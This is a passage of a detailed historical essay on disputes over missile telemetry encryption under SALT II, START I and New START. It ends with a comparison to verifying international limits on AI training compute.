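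The share of encrypted channels doesn't show how much the analysts lost, because one readable acceleration trace is more useful than a dozen temperature traces. *Soviet test coding stymies U.S. monitoring efforts* (Gertz, 1985) quoted a secret 1984 government report, leaked to the Washington Times, as saying that the United States had no "alternative, normally available sources of data" on whether the three missiles complied with the treaty. The word "normally" left room for exceptions, and American analysts did get usable data from at least one SS-25 test.

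### A promise about an unratified treaty

The fact sheet accompanying Reagan's first report to Congress on Soviet noncompliance, in January 1984, sets out the American legal position (Reagan Library, 1984). A government that has signed a treaty but not yet ratified it must not take actions that would "defeat the object and purpose" of the treaty. That duty ends once the government makes clear that it will not ratify, as the United States did in 1981. From then on each side had only a political commitment, which had no legal force. The administration therefore found that Soviet encryption had violated a legal obligation before 1981 and a political commitment afterwards. In February 1985, the White House's *Soviet Noncompliance with Arms Control Agreements* (1985) repeated the finding but dated the violation of the political commitment from 1982, the year Reagan and the Soviet leadership exchanged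 promises.

The charge of a legal violation is weak. The fact sheet names no test from before 1981, and the large increase in encryption seems to have come around that year or later. By 1985 the administration was also urging the Soviet Union to return to its practices of June 1979, which implies that the United States could accept them. Any legal violation would therefore have to have occurred in the eighteen months or so after the signing, and been serious enough to defeat the purpose of the whole treaty.

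The charge that the Soviets had broken a political commitment doesn't have these problems, and the Soviets gave two answers to it that were hard to reconcile. In public and through diplomats, they insisted that their encryption stayed within what SALT II permitted. In the Standing Consultative Commission, according to Gertz, American officials asked why the Soviet Union had concealed data from an SS-25 test. The Soviet commissioner denied the charge, but added that the two sides "have no strict obligations to act in accordance" with an unratified treaty. His point about obligations was legally defensible, but Soviet leaders had promised to observe the treaty anyway.

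Ralph Earle, who led the American delegation at the end of the SALT II talks, held the "subjective view" that the Soviets increased encryption when the United States made it clear that it would not ratify the treaty. If he was right, Soviet officials had seen limiting encryption as part of what they were offering in return for a treaty in force. That would help explain the timing, but Soviet engineers also had more to hide because of new missiles, including the SS-24 and SS-25, which began flying soon afterwards.

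### Was the SS-25 a new missile?

Carter's negotiators had first proposed banning all new types of ICBM. The Soviets refused, and the two sides settled on one each, which let the United States go ahead with its planned MX missile. Since the Soviet Union had used its allowance on the SS-24, the SS-25 was legal only as a modernised version of an existing missile. Soviet officials said it was an update of the SS-13, a single-warhead missile from the 1960s. To qualify, it had to have the same number of stages and type of propellant as the SS-13 and stay within the 5% limits on size and weight.

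The administration grew more certain of a Soviet violation as the tests went on. In January 1984 it called the evidence "somewhat ambiguous" and the SS-25 a "probable violation". By February 1985, after two years of tests, it considered the evidence convincing and dropped the word "probable". According to *Further Cheating by Soviets on Arms Control Uncovered* (Gertz, 1986), a secret report of December 1985 drew on more than twenty flights and described the SS-25 as "a completely different missile" with 50% more throw-weight than the SS-13. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency later gave the 50% figure publicly.

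Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the Soviet chief of staff, replied in June 1986 that the Americans had underestimated the SS-13's throw-weight and overestimated the SS-25's. The American estimates can be expressed as 100 units for the SS-13 and 150 for the SS-25. The treaty allowed the SS-25 at most 1.05 times the throw-weight of the SS-13. For the SS-25 to comply, if the Americans were right about its throw-weight, the SS-13's true figure would have to be about 143 units, or 43% above their estimate. If they had instead underestimated the SS-13 and overestimated the SS-25 by the same percentage, each error would have to be nearly 18%.

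Errors of that size would be large but not absurd, since American estimates of the SS-8's weight had once differed by a factor of four. *SALT Shakers* (Miller, 1985) cited the Arms Control Association, a private group that supported SALT, as reporting that the United States had less solid intelligence on the SS-13 than on newer and more important missiles. Steven Miller, who taught defence studies at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, saw the SS-25 case as a dispute over unclear evidence about the facts, since the treaty itself was clear.

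Encryption caused only part of that uncertainty. The 5% test compares two missiles, so even perfect SS-25 data would have left the Americans relying on whatever they had collected about the SS-13 years before. The Soviet Union could have done much to settle the matter by disclosing the weights of both missiles, but it would not release its specifications. Miller noted that it had been more forthcoming in the mid-1970s, when it gave the United States information showing that some suspicious new silos did not contain missiles.

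The administration also argued that the SS-25 broke SALT II even if it was only an update. In that case, its single reentry vehicle had to make up at least half the throw-weight, and the administration said it failed this rule "based on the one test for which data are available". A single test could violate the rule, which covered flight-testing as well as deployment, but one test is weak evidence for a measurement. The rule was meant to prevent quick conversion to several warheads. In the secret 1987 directive, the administration expected the Soviets to test, within three years, a new version of the SS-25 that might have a multiple-warhead option.

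The Americans were probably right about the SS-25, because they reported a 50% excess, ten times the allowance. But if they could establish that from largely encrypted tests, encryption had made verification less precise, not impossible. A monitor whose estimates may be off by 15% can still detect a missile that exceeds the older one by 50%, but can't reliably detect one that exceeds it by 10%. Only American intelligence officers knew how much precision they had lost.

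Hackett believed that the Soviets had encrypted the SS-25's data to stop the United States from proving that the missile was new. They may have, but Gertz pointed out that analysts also used telemetry to judge how dangerous a missile was and to plan defences against it. Soviet engineers could have encrypted the same channels out of an ordinary wish for military secrecy.

### The question the Americans would not answer

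SALT II allowed telemetry encryption unless it impeded verification, so an American complaint had to show that Soviet encryption did so. The United States asked the Soviet Union to stop encrypting telemetry, which was more than the treaty required. It also suggested that the Soviets return to their encryption practice from when the two leaders signed the treaty.

Soviet officials answered with a question, which two sources report differently. The CIA's *SCC-XXIX Decision Document* (1985), in which several American agencies prepared for the Standing Consultative Commission's autumn session that year, records that the Soviets had asked the United States to designate the telemetry channels it needed for verification. In Gertz's account of the 1984 report, the Soviet commissioner asked which information the Americans could not pick up. Either way, the United States declined to answer.

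The question was legally fair, since a government accused of hiding something it was obliged to show can reasonably ask what that is. But answering it risked the kind of disclosure that Graybeal had warned against in 1979. If the Americans had replied that they needed the fuel-flow channel from SS-25 tests, for example, Soviet engineers would have learned that the Americans had no adequate substitute for it in photographs, radar or the remaining open channels.

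The measurements missing from the American list would also have been informative, because their absence would have meant that the Americans either had no use for them or were getting them some other way. Soviet engineers could then have looked for that other way and blocked it. A list of what the United States could not receive would have helped them even more, since it would have described the limits of the American collectors. According to Gertz, the administration gave this risk as its reason for refusing.

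The United States gave no particulars, so its complaint remained a general one about the "nature and extent" of encryption on new missiles, a phrase used in both the 1984 and 1985 findings. Soviet officials could reply just as generally that they had stayed within the rules, and Miller wrote that they pressed for more specific charges.

The Americans' best attempt to avoid this problem was their proposal to return to the practices of June 1979. Soviet engineers knew what they had encrypted then, so they would have known how to comply, and the Americans would have disclosed only that they could manage with that much encryption. But neither the SS-24 nor the SS-25 had flown by June 1979, so someone would have had to decide which channels on a new missile corresponded to the unencrypted channels on an old one.

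The treaty also did not freeze the practices of 1979. The agencies planned to tell the Soviets that a major shortcoming of SALT II was that they could interpret it to "change the rules in the middle of the game," and that this was contrary to the spirit in which the United States had signed. This came close to conceding the Soviet legal argument, and Graybeal had told senators in 1979 that the Soviets cared only about the letter of an agreement.

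American officials may have overestimated how much their silence protected. SALT II listed the quantities it limited, and Soviet engineers knew best which channels would reveal them. In August 1985 the Washington Times also reported that the United States had no other regular source of data on three named missiles, though the secret report had been drafted on the assumption that the Soviets already knew this. But the Soviets presumably did not know how good the American estimates were without the encrypted channels, and a list of the parameters the United States wanted would have helped them work it out. The American government had still not settled on such a list in November 1990, when White House staff asked which parameters the intelligence agencies would want under START, according to the National Reconnaissance Office's *Telemetry Signal Parameters* (1990).

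The United States had the same difficulty with a violation it had apparently managed to detect. The secret report of December 1985 included a finding on the throw-weight of a submarine-launched missile, but the administration left that finding out of the public version. Gertz's sources said it did so because the detection had involved sensitive equipment. Three months earlier, the agencies had still been asking for a decision on whether to mention the missile's throw-weight to the Soviets.

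Angelo Codevilla, an intelligence specialist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, blamed the design of the American systems. He told Gertz that the United States had spent billions of dollars on equipment for monitoring a cooperative Soviet Union. The designers had worried about sensitivity and the number of channels they could collect, he said, but never about how the Soviets would respond once they learned of the equipment. Codevilla was a critic of 1970s arms control, but the Soviets' use of encryption supports his criticism of the design.

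### A hazy rule and a clear case

Miller considered encryption both the clearest and the murkiest of the compliance disputes, because Soviet behaviour had unmistakably changed but SALT II was "maddeningly vague" about what was allowed. He argued that because the United States never ratified the treaty, the two sides never developed the shared habits that might have made up for the vague text. Even Reagan's officials conceded that deciding when encryption was extensive enough to impede verification was a "judgment call".

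Critics who saw plain cheating had less patience with this. Hackett called encryption part of a pattern of violations of the letter and spirit of the agreements. The president's General Advisory Committee on Arms Control and Disarmament, an independent panel, complained in a report now at the Reagan Library that the Soviet Union had refused to help resolve doubts, even though it might have resolved them by no longer encrypting test telemetry.

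Miller was right that the rule was vague, but a vague rule can still have clear cases. If the Soviets had encrypted ten channels out of fifty, the dispute would have depended on which ten, and the Americans could not have made their case without naming them. Encrypting nearly all the channels on the kinds of missile that SALT II was meant to limit impedes verification on almost any reading of the rule, especially when the encrypting state offers no substitute data. The critics were therefore right that Soviet encryption impeded verification, but they were less convincing about its purpose. If "deliberate" denial means denial intended to frustrate verification, the United States asserted that intention in its published findings but did not prove it there.

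### What the two sides discussed in Geneva

In July 1985 Miller wrote that the Soviet Union was refusing to discuss SALT II compliance in the Standing Consultative Commission because the United States had refused to ratify the treaty. The American records show that this was too sweeping. In 1984 Soviet officials had assured the Americans that their forces were under strict orders not to conceal missiles and launchers, according to Gertz. (The drafters of the secret report countered that the United States had never seen an uncovered SS-25 canister and its launcher at the test site.)

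The agencies' paper of September 1985 contains more examples. In April of that year the Soviet side proposed adopting a procedure that the two governments had negotiated in 1979 for dismantling submarine missile launchers. At the start of the same session it announced that it had deployed 18 SS-25 launchers. In August its commissioner wrote to deny that the Soviet Union had exceeded its 1979 total of missile launchers and bombers. The Soviets had even raised their own complaint under Article XII of SALT II, which prohibits circumventing the treaty.

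Soviet officials were evidently willing to discuss SALT II when it suited them. On encryption, they denied the charge, noted that the treaty was unratified, and asked a question they could expect the Americans not to answer. Miller may have had such replies in mind, since in practice they differed little from a refusal.

In *Arms Control Discourse*, Everard puts much of the blame on the United States, arguing that the first Reagan administration played down the Commission and failed to use it to resolve compliance questions. The 1985 paper partly supports him. On encryption, the American delegation was to repeat the president's finding and call for a halt, an approach "substantively unchanged" from the previous session. The director of the CIA wanted the delegation to say clearly that the practice was unacceptable, but also to keep the matter "low-key". On the SS-25, the delegation was to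 declare the violation irreversible, since the Soviets could not unlearn the results of the tests, and then drop the subject.

Reagan told Congress in 1987 that the United States had raised the SALT II issues in the Commission and elsewhere for three years without getting any violation corrected, so Everard's criticism would go too far if it meant that the administration had kept quiet. But the American delegation had little to negotiate with, because it had instructions to restate a verdict and no authority to say what evidence would change it. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* lists the belief that the Commission could produce satisfactory answers among the assumptions of arms control that had proved false. That fairly describes the result on encryption, though both delegations contributed to it.

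### The decision of May 1986

In June 1985 Reagan agreed to go on observing SALT II for the time being, and he had a Poseidon missile submarine dismantled to keep American forces within its limits. The Soviet government still accused the United States of gradually "crawling" out of the treaty, in a statement through the news agency Tass, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Say U.S. Tries to Wreck Arms Accords*. SALT II would have expired at the end of 1985 even if the Senate had approved it.

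On 27 May 1986 Reagan announced that the United States would base its future forces on the Soviet threat, not on the limits in the SALT agreements. "SALT II will no longer be a benchmark," an official told the Los Angeles Times (1986). Reagan's statement, published by the Reagan Library (1986), has one sentence on encryption, after the SS-25 missile and before a radar at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, which the United States considered a violation of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Reagan also complained of the Soviet arms build-up and the lack of progress in the Geneva arms reduction talks.

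Some of his objections to SALT II would have remained even if the Soviet Union had complied with it and left its telemetry readable. He said the treaty's most basic problem was that it allowed both sides to build up their forces. At the signing, the United States had 550 launchers for ICBMs with multiple warheads and the Soviet Union had about 600, but the treaty allowed each side 820.

In the 1987 report, Reagan gave the continuing pattern of Soviet noncompliance as his primary reason for the decision and listed extensive encryption as one of four violations of SALT II. Encryption had a particular place in that argument because, as Miller had observed, the Soviets could correct it. They could not undo the SS-25's test flights, but they could have sent more data unencrypted on the next one. Each further encrypted test made it easier for Reagan to say that the Soviets were not trying to meet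 American concerns.

Even so, encryption was probably not decisive. Reagan was abandoning a treaty that he considered badly flawed and that had already expired, and the SS-25 and the build-up would have been reason enough. His response also had nothing to do with telemetry. He ordered the air force to keep fitting B-52s with cruise missiles beyond the 130 bombers that SALT II in effect allowed, without retiring other weapons to compensate.

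The two governments met once more over the decision in July 1986, at a special session of the Standing Consultative Commission that the Soviets had requested. Djerejian (1986) said in *Statement by Deputy Press Secretary for Foreign Affairs Djerejian* that the White House expected the Soviets to address American complaints there as well. The Americans repeated Reagan's invitation to a policy of mutual restraint, and by Reagan's account the Soviet response was negative. The 131st bomber entered service on 28 November 1986. In his March 1987 report, Reagan summarised the SALT II violations in the introduction but left them out of the detailed findings because the United States no longer observed the treaty.

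## The START treaties: a near-total ban, then a voluntary exchange

George Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev signed START I, the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, in Moscow on 31 July 1991. Article X of the treaty obliges a state to broadcast its test telemetry openly and, with a few narrow exceptions, makes encryption a violation in itself. The negotiators chose this rule instead of trying to define "impedes verification" better than the SALT II negotiators had.

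Article IX kept the old rule on concealment but made it stricter. The text in Equipo Nizkor's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* omits the word "deliberate", which SALT had used, so a government could no longer defend itself by saying that it had not meant to obstruct verification. It also expressly applies the rule to test ranges. But a state still breaks Article IX only if its concealment impedes verification, so a dispute about a covered launcher could still depend on how much a satellite had missed, a question that doesn't arise under Article X.

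### What Article X requires

START I required the testing state to take measurements on board the missile in every flight test and broadcast all of them. SALT II had no such requirement. According to the US government's analysis of START I, available on the Federation of American Scientists website, the requirement prevented a state from withholding the tape of a test on the grounds that the missile broadcast nothing.

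Article X also bans any activity that denies "full access" to telemetry, and names four such activities. A state may not encrypt the signal or jam it by transmitting interference on the same frequency. It may not use narrow directional beaming, which aims the signal so that only receivers in a small area can pick it up. It also may not encapsulate the data, either in an ejectable capsule like the "tape bucket" that worried American officials in 1979 or in a recoverable reentry vehicle. The two governments decided not to define narrow beaming. They issued a joint statement that the ban was meant to make missiles broadcast almost equally in all directions, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of Declarations and Statements Associated with the Treaty*.

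This made complaints much easier to bring than under SALT II. The Americans now had to show only that the Soviet Union had encrypted the signal, not what information the encryption had denied them. In the 1980s the Soviets had asked which channels the Americans needed, but that question no longer mattered legally because the duty covered every channel.

The testing state still decides what to measure and how to process and transmit the results. A government could therefore leave the fuel-flow sensor off a missile and have no fuel-flow data to broadcast. But its own engineers would also lose that measurement, which is a serious drawback.

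### Tapes, deadlines and playback machines

Because a listening post can be in the wrong place or a signal can fade, Article X also obliges the testing state to hand over recordings, under the detailed rules of the Telemetry Protocol. The U.S. State Department's *Protocol on Telemetric Information* (2002), which includes later amendments, gives the testing state 65 days after each flight test to deliver tapes of everything the missile broadcast, along with any encapsulated recordings it recovers. Each tape must come with a summary that identifies any periods when the recording failed or was of poor quality.

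If the receiving state finds a tape incomplete or too poor to process, it can complain, and the testing state then has 45 days to explain the problem or, if possible, supply a new copy. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Telemetric Information*, another official American commentary, gives the original deadlines, which were shorter, as 50 days for the tapes and 30 for the answer, with 45 days in between for the receiving state to complain. A replacement tape could therefore arrive 125 days after the test without either state missing a deadline. If the receiving state was still dissatisfied, it could go to the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission, START's counterpart to the Standing Consultative Commission.

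Each side could also compare the tapes it received with the broadcasts it had recorded. A government that doctored a tape could not know which parts of the original signal the other side had recorded.

Each country also needed machines that could play the other's tapes. The Protocol required a demonstration of tapes and playback equipment within 120 days of signature, and another whenever either side changed its equipment. An annex in the Federation of American Scientists' *Protocol on Telemetric Information* records that the Americans demonstrated equipment in Washington in August 1992 and the Russians in Moscow the following January. Each government then had to deliver its machines to the other, install them at its own cost and make sure they worked. The commission had much less to interpret than its predecessor but far more practical work to do. At least eight of its 55 numbered agreements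 dealt with telemetry, according to a list from the U.S. Department of Defense, including agreements on playback equipment, training, spare parts and the later deadlines.

### What the receiving state could read

A recording is of little use to someone who doesn't know how the missile's data is arranged. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a missile transmits 50 frames a second, each containing 100 eight-bit words. The tape then holds 40,000 bits for every second of flight. With a description of the format, an analyst can find where each frame begins and read word 17 as a positive whole number, such as 153. But the analyst also needs to know what word 17 measures and its conversion factor. If it measures acceleration in steps of 0.4 metres per second squared, then 153 means the missile was accelerating at 61.2 metres per second squared.

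Under the Protocol, the testing state has to explain the format of everything the missile broadcasts, except what comes from a reentry vehicle. The explanation has to cover any data compression. This matters because well-compressed data, like encrypted data, can look random to an eavesdropper. The state has to supply names and conversion factors only for the data needed to determine how the missile accelerated, when its rocket stages and bus (the mechanism that releases the warheads) separated, and when it commanded and carried out the release of each reentry vehicle.

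That short list matches what START I limited. The treaty capped the total throw-weight of each side's deployed ballistic missiles at 3,600 tonnes, starting seven years after entry into force. It also limited warheads, and generally counted a new type of missile as carrying the largest number of reentry vehicles it had carried in a flight test. If the bus performed the maneuvers for releasing a reentry vehicle without releasing one, that counted too. A monitor therefore needed acceleration to estimate throw-weight and release times to count warheads.

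Fuel flow is not on the list, although acceleration alone doesn't reveal a missile's size. START I gave monitors other ways to determine size. Each side declared technical data for its missiles and exhibited every type to the other's inspectors. If a state declared a new type on the basis of launch-weight, the other side could have the missile weighed, or its weight established by another agreed method. Suppose inspectors find that missile A, from the earlier example, weighs 100 tonnes. The acceleration curve gives a ratio of starting mass to fuel flow of 200 seconds, so the missile must burn 500 kilograms a second. The fuel-flow channel would confirm this. If the missile measured fuel flow, it had to broadcast the result unencrypted. The channel would not be labelled, but analysts could look for it with the methods Brandwein described.

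Besides the tapes, the testing state had to calculate and hand over a three-dimensional acceleration profile for all stages and the bus. The Protocol requires a precision better than 0.1 metres per second squared and at least five values a second. For missile A, with its 8-tonne throw-weight and final acceleration of 60 metres per second squared, a change of 0.1 at burnout corresponds to about 42 kilograms if the thrust hasn't changed. That is roughly 0.5% of the throw-weight, a tenth of the 5% margin in SALT II.

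The profile can also reveal the release of a warhead. If a bus and its load weigh 1,000 kilograms and a small motor accelerates them at 2 metres per second squared, dropping a 100-kilogram reentry vehicle raises the acceleration to about 2.2. Analysts could compare the releases shown in the profile with the commands on the tape.

A state that left the accelerometer off the missile still had to provide a profile. According to the official commentary, it would have to calculate one from other data, such as radar tracking, or from engineering estimates if it had no relevant measurements. The treaty allowed a less precise profile only where the required precision was impossible. Because the testing state did the calculation, the other side could trust the profile only as far as it could check it against the tapes and intercepted signals.

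### What a state could still hide

Article X(6) let each side encrypt or encapsulate data in up to eleven flight tests a year. No more than four of these could involve any one type of missile that had flown with a bus, and a test that used both methods counted twice. The Protocol restricted each method further, which made the exception narrower than these limits alone.

A state may encrypt data only in tests of former or retired missile types and in at most two tests a year of one existing type. It must announce that type at least 30 days before the first such test, and can't switch to another until it has retired that one. Even then, it may encrypt only data about the front section, which holds the reentry vehicles, and only after that section or its elements have separated from the bus or the final stage.

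Encapsulation is mainly for the plasma phase of reentry, when hot, electrically charged gas around the reentry vehicle blocks radio signals and the vehicle must record its data or lose it. Where possible, the vehicle must also broadcast its measurements from before and after the plasma phase, and repeat some of those it made during it, so that the other side can check that the tape it receives later is genuine. The American Minuteman II could encapsulate reentry vehicle data throughout its flight, since redesigning an old missile would have been difficult and expensive. The only "former types" in the treaty, Minuteman I and Polaris A-3, were also American, so the exceptions evidently took some account of existing American programmes.

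States protected warhead secrets mostly by withholding explanations of their test data. In an ordinary test, a state had to broadcast reentry vehicle data unencrypted and hand over the tape, but it did not even have to explain the data's format.

| Data under START I | Broadcast unencrypted | Recording handed over | Format explained | Names and conversion factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceleration, separation times and release times | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
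| Other data from the stages and bus, such as fuel flow | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reentry vehicle data, ordinary test | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Reentry vehicle data, test with permitted encryption | Not after separation | Yes, still encrypted | No | No |

SALT II's rule depended on whether data was relevant to verification, which nobody could check in an encrypted signal. The START I negotiators based their rule on which part of the missile sent the signal and when in the flight it was sent. A monitor can usually tell, without decrypting anything, whether a signal comes from a rocket stage or a reentry vehicle and whether the two have separated. The treaty therefore exposed the motion of the stages and bus, which revealed throw-weight and the number of warheads, but let designers keep some information about a warhead's descent private.

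A state might try to hide data about the rocket stages in the reentry vehicle's signal. Article X(3) forbids this, but the other side could not detect it directly if the signal was encrypted. The state would gain little, though, because it would also have to leave the data out of its open broadcast, where the other side could notice a channel missing from a familiar missile, and it would still owe the other side an acceleration profile.

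A confidentiality annex, the U.S. State Department's *Releasability of Telemetric Information*, bars the receiving government from publishing the tapes or the accompanying data unless both sides agree. START I therefore opened missile tests to the rival government without requiring either side to share its recordings with the public or other countries.

### The alternatives of 1990

In November 1990, eight months before the signing, American officials wrote memos about a problem that a ban on encryption doesn't solve. A missile can transmit unencrypted data so weakly, or in such an awkward form, that a distant antenna can't make it out. The strength of a radio signal falls with the square of the distance. If a missile transmits at one watt instead of ten, the same antenna can receive it from only about a third as far away, which matters most for satellites.

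The National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which runs American spy satellites, wanted the Soviets to keep to their "current practices" in the power and form of their telemetry signals. It opposed the alternative, a one-watt limit. This was presumably a minimum that a missile would have to meet, and the NRO evidently considered it too low. Rodgers (1990) passed on the NRO's case in *DNRO Input on START Delegation Questions on "One Watt"*, a reply to questions from Richard Burt, who had covered the encryption dispute for the New York Times in 1979 and was by then the chief American negotiator. The declassified memo mentions "difficulties" in collecting one-watt telemetry, but the details are withheld.

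In late November, the White House asked the intelligence agencies which signal parameters they would want, because it hoped to have another option ready before Soviet experts arrived in Washington about ten days later. The National Reconnaissance Office's *Telemetry Parameter Definitions for START* (1990) shows that the agencies disagreed. Admiral William Studeman, the director of the NSA, favoured negotiating detailed technical parameters from the start, while an official named MacEachin was still pursuing "current practices" or a variation on it. NRO staff proposed four parameters, which censors have removed from the released copy, and stressed that the definitions would have to be precise.

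The National Reconnaissance Office (NRO) still preferred a more general duty, under which each side would maintain practices "sufficient" for the other to monitor the treaty. The text would define sufficient practices as the current ones for power and modulation (how a radio wave carries data). If conditions changed, the two sides would have to hold technical exchanges to restore sufficiency. The NRO also recommended exchanging tapes and information about telemetry characteristics.

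Each option had a drawback that the SALT II dispute had already made clear. Naming exact parameters would have required the kind of disclosure the Americans had refused to make in the 1980s. Preserving current practices would have revealed less, but the NRO itself called the resulting data "adequate but not robust", and a missile that had never flown had no practices to preserve. A duty to provide sufficient data could adapt to new missiles and new collectors. On its own, though, it was the "impedes verification" test restated as an obligation, and a complaint would again have required the Americans to explain why a signal was insufficient. Defining sufficiency by current practices would have reduced that difficulty but not removed it.

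Article X sets no transmission power, does not mention current practices or sufficiency, and expressly leaves the method of transmission to the testing state. It makes the exchange of tapes, which the NRO had suggested as a supplement, a central duty. This was a sensible trade, since a government that receives a full recording depends less on the strength of the signal. But a state that had intercepted only a faint signal would have less to compare the tape with, a problem the treaty partly addressed by requiring advance notice of tests. According to a US notice quoted by Russian Life (2009), a state had to announce each test with its telemetry frequencies and type of modulation, and say whether it would use encryption or encapsulation. If a state cut its transmission power drastically, the other could also argue that it was denying "full access".

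The two governments tried out part of the arrangement before ratification. Two days before the signing, they exchanged identical statements promising to stop encrypting and jamming telemetry from 28 November 1991, for up to a year. A decade of argument over SALT II had not produced such a commitment. The promise was voluntary and stricter than the treaty in that it had no exceptions, but it did not yet require either side to hand over tapes.

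### Missing tapes and unresolved complaints

START I entered into force in December 1994 and, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, expired on 5 December 2009. Disputes about telemetry continued but had narrowed. The Washington Times (2010) reported that the 2005 American compliance report included complaints that Russia had failed to provide some telemetry tapes and had blocked inspections of warheads on mobile missiles.

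The Americans could complain about an overdue tape without revealing any secrets, by pointing to the test, the deadline and the missing delivery. They could also do so without accusing Russia of exceeding a limit. In *State Dept. Report Supports New START; Post's Initial Story Misleading*, the Arms Control Association quoted the next American report, from 2010, as finding that Russia had complied with the central limits throughout the treaty's 15-year term.

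Despite the treaty's precise duties, a number of long-standing issues remained unresolved when it expired, according to the 2010 report as described by The Moscow Times (2010). The report attributed several disputes to different readings of the complex rules on inspection and verification. Rose Gottemoeller, who had negotiated the successor treaty for the United States, told senators that the old disputes had no practical bearing on the new treaty. She had good grounds for this, at least on telemetry, because the new treaty had dropped most of the duties in question.

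### New START and the optional exchange

Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed New START on 8 April 2010. During the negotiations, the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American group that supported the treaty, reported that telemetry was holding up an agreement. Russia objected to sharing data as before because it was the only side building new missiles. Under equal rules, Russia would have given the Americans recordings of its new designs in exchange for recordings of missiles that had been in service for years.

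The compromise in New START was an exchange of telemetry on up to five launches a year. Under the annex published by the U.S. Department of Defense, the launching state chooses which launches to consider for exchange. For those launches, it must announce the frequencies and modulation in advance, and it may not encrypt the data it might hand over or deny access to the signal. For every other launch, it may use "any method of denying access" to its broadcasts. START I had banned encryption with limited exceptions.

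The recordings also came with less explanation. The annex requires a description of the format, but not names, conversion factors or an acceleration profile. In the earlier example, the receiving state would learn that word 17 was an eight-bit number with a value of 153, but would have to work out that it represented an acceleration. The annex excludes all data from reentry vehicles.

Neither side was entitled to telemetry from the five launches, because the exchange could begin only after the Bilateral Consultative Commission, the treaty's implementation body, had agreed on how much each side would provide. The commission's *Decision on the Number of Launches of ICBMs and SLBMs* (2012) set the amount at one launch each from the previous year, and its decision of the same title (2013) did the same. TASS (2016) reported that the two countries had agreed on another exchange for 2016.

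The process was also slow. The parties made the first decision on 7 February 2012 and then had 60 days to hand over the recordings, so data from a launch in February 2011 could arrive fourteen months later. Under START I, the deadline had been 65 days after the test.

Critics saw this as a retreat. The Daily Signal, a conservative American outlet, argued that the negotiators had reduced telemetry from a means of verification to a transparency measure, then weakened that measure by settling for one launch. It expected Russia to hand over data from ageing missiles while encrypting tests of new ones, including a heavy ICBM planned for 2018. As a result, it argued, the United States would know less and less about how many warheads the new missiles could carry and how far Russia could expand its deployed forces if it left the treaty.

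Supporters of New START replied that the treaty no longer limited what telemetry measured. It had no cap on throw-weight, and it counted the warheads actually on deployed missiles, which inspectors could check, instead of a number derived from flight tests. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation quoted Robert Gates, the secretary of defence, as saying, "We don't need telemetry to monitor compliance with this treaty." It also cited the argument that better intelligence collection is not in itself a legitimate reason for a verification rule. The official description of the treaty, on the Federation of American Scientists' website, likewise gives "increased transparency" as the purpose of the exchange.

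The supporters had the better argument about compliance. If a treaty does not limit throw-weight, hiding it does not conceal a violation. It would also have been hard to persuade Russia to disclose data about new missiles merely because the United States wanted it. But the critics were right that the United States was giving up something useful. Telemetry can help show how many warheads a missile could carry, beyond the number an inspector counts on it today. New START limited deployed warheads but not this spare capacity, so the critics were really objecting to the treaty's choice of limits, which a stronger telemetry annex would have addressed only indirectly.

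Their prediction about old missiles also exposed a weakness of the exchange. The launching state chose which tests to offer, so the recordings were not a fair sample of its programme. A government with something to hide could satisfy the annex every year by offering recordings of a missile that the other side already understood.

### Suspension and expiry

In January 2023 the United States accused Russia for the first time of violating New START, because Russia had refused inspections and would not meet to discuss compliance, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. At the end of February, Russia suspended its participation. The US government called the suspension legally invalid and began withholding information of its own.

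Telemetry was among the things the United States withheld. In June 2023 the State Department said it would not provide telemetric information unilaterally, according to Inside Defense. It argued that the treaty called for an exchange, and that Russia had refused to meet in the commission to agree on one. The American legal position was sound, since the annex makes every exchange depend on such an agreement. The same provision let either government stop the exchange of recordings by not agreeing on a number, without encrypting anything it was supposed to leave unencrypted. START I did not have this weakness, because it required a tape for each flight test.

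By then the dispute had spread well beyond telemetry. In the U.S. State Department's *2024 New START Treaty Implementation Report* (2025), the United States said it could not give details of Russia's total strategic forces because Russia had stopped supplying the data and notifications that the treaty required. Recordings from one launch a year would have supplied little of the missing information.

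New START expired in February 2026 along with its telemetry annex, which ended the last duty under the START treaties to hand over recordings or leave any missile test unencrypted. A separate 1988 agreement provides for advance notice of missile launches, but it covers only the planned date, the launch area and the area where the reentry vehicles will come down.

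## How AI workloads differ from missile tests as things to monitor

START I required states to broadcast their test data and hand over recordings because a ban on encryption achieves nothing if the missile transmits nothing. A missile in flight can send data to its engineers only by radio, and its owner cannot stop the signal from crossing borders. An AI data centre normally broadcasts no such signal. Its chips exchange data over cables inside the building, and the operator keeps the training log on disks it controls. Banning the encryption of AI workloads would therefore give a foreign monitor nothing more to read.

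The nearest missile equivalent to an AI workload is a test that uses encapsulation, where the testing state keeps the only recording. Encryption becomes an obstacle once a verifier has some access. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), gives the example of network taps, which would copy the data passing between chips so that a verifier could compare it with the operator's declarations. The taps would work only if the chips sent that data unencrypted or the operator shared the key. Someone would first have to install them inside the building, and SALT II gave neither side the right to install equipment in the other's facilities.

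Training that spans several data centres is a partial exception, because the sites have to send each other updates over cables that a foreign agency might be able to tap. A ban on encryption would let that agency read the updates, but it would also let any other eavesdropper read them.

### What an agreement might limit

Fuel flow mattered under SALT II because the treaty limited missile weight. What an AI agreement limits will likewise determine which records matter, and existing proposals differ widely on what to limit.

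The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which believes that superintelligent AI built with present methods would probably be catastrophic, has published a complete draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and any later training of a finished model above 10²³ FLOP. Runs above 10²² FLOP would need advance approval and monitoring. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times the limit for a training run, and the run of 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP used as an example earlier would be six times the limit. The treaty would allow clusters more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips only in monitored facilities.

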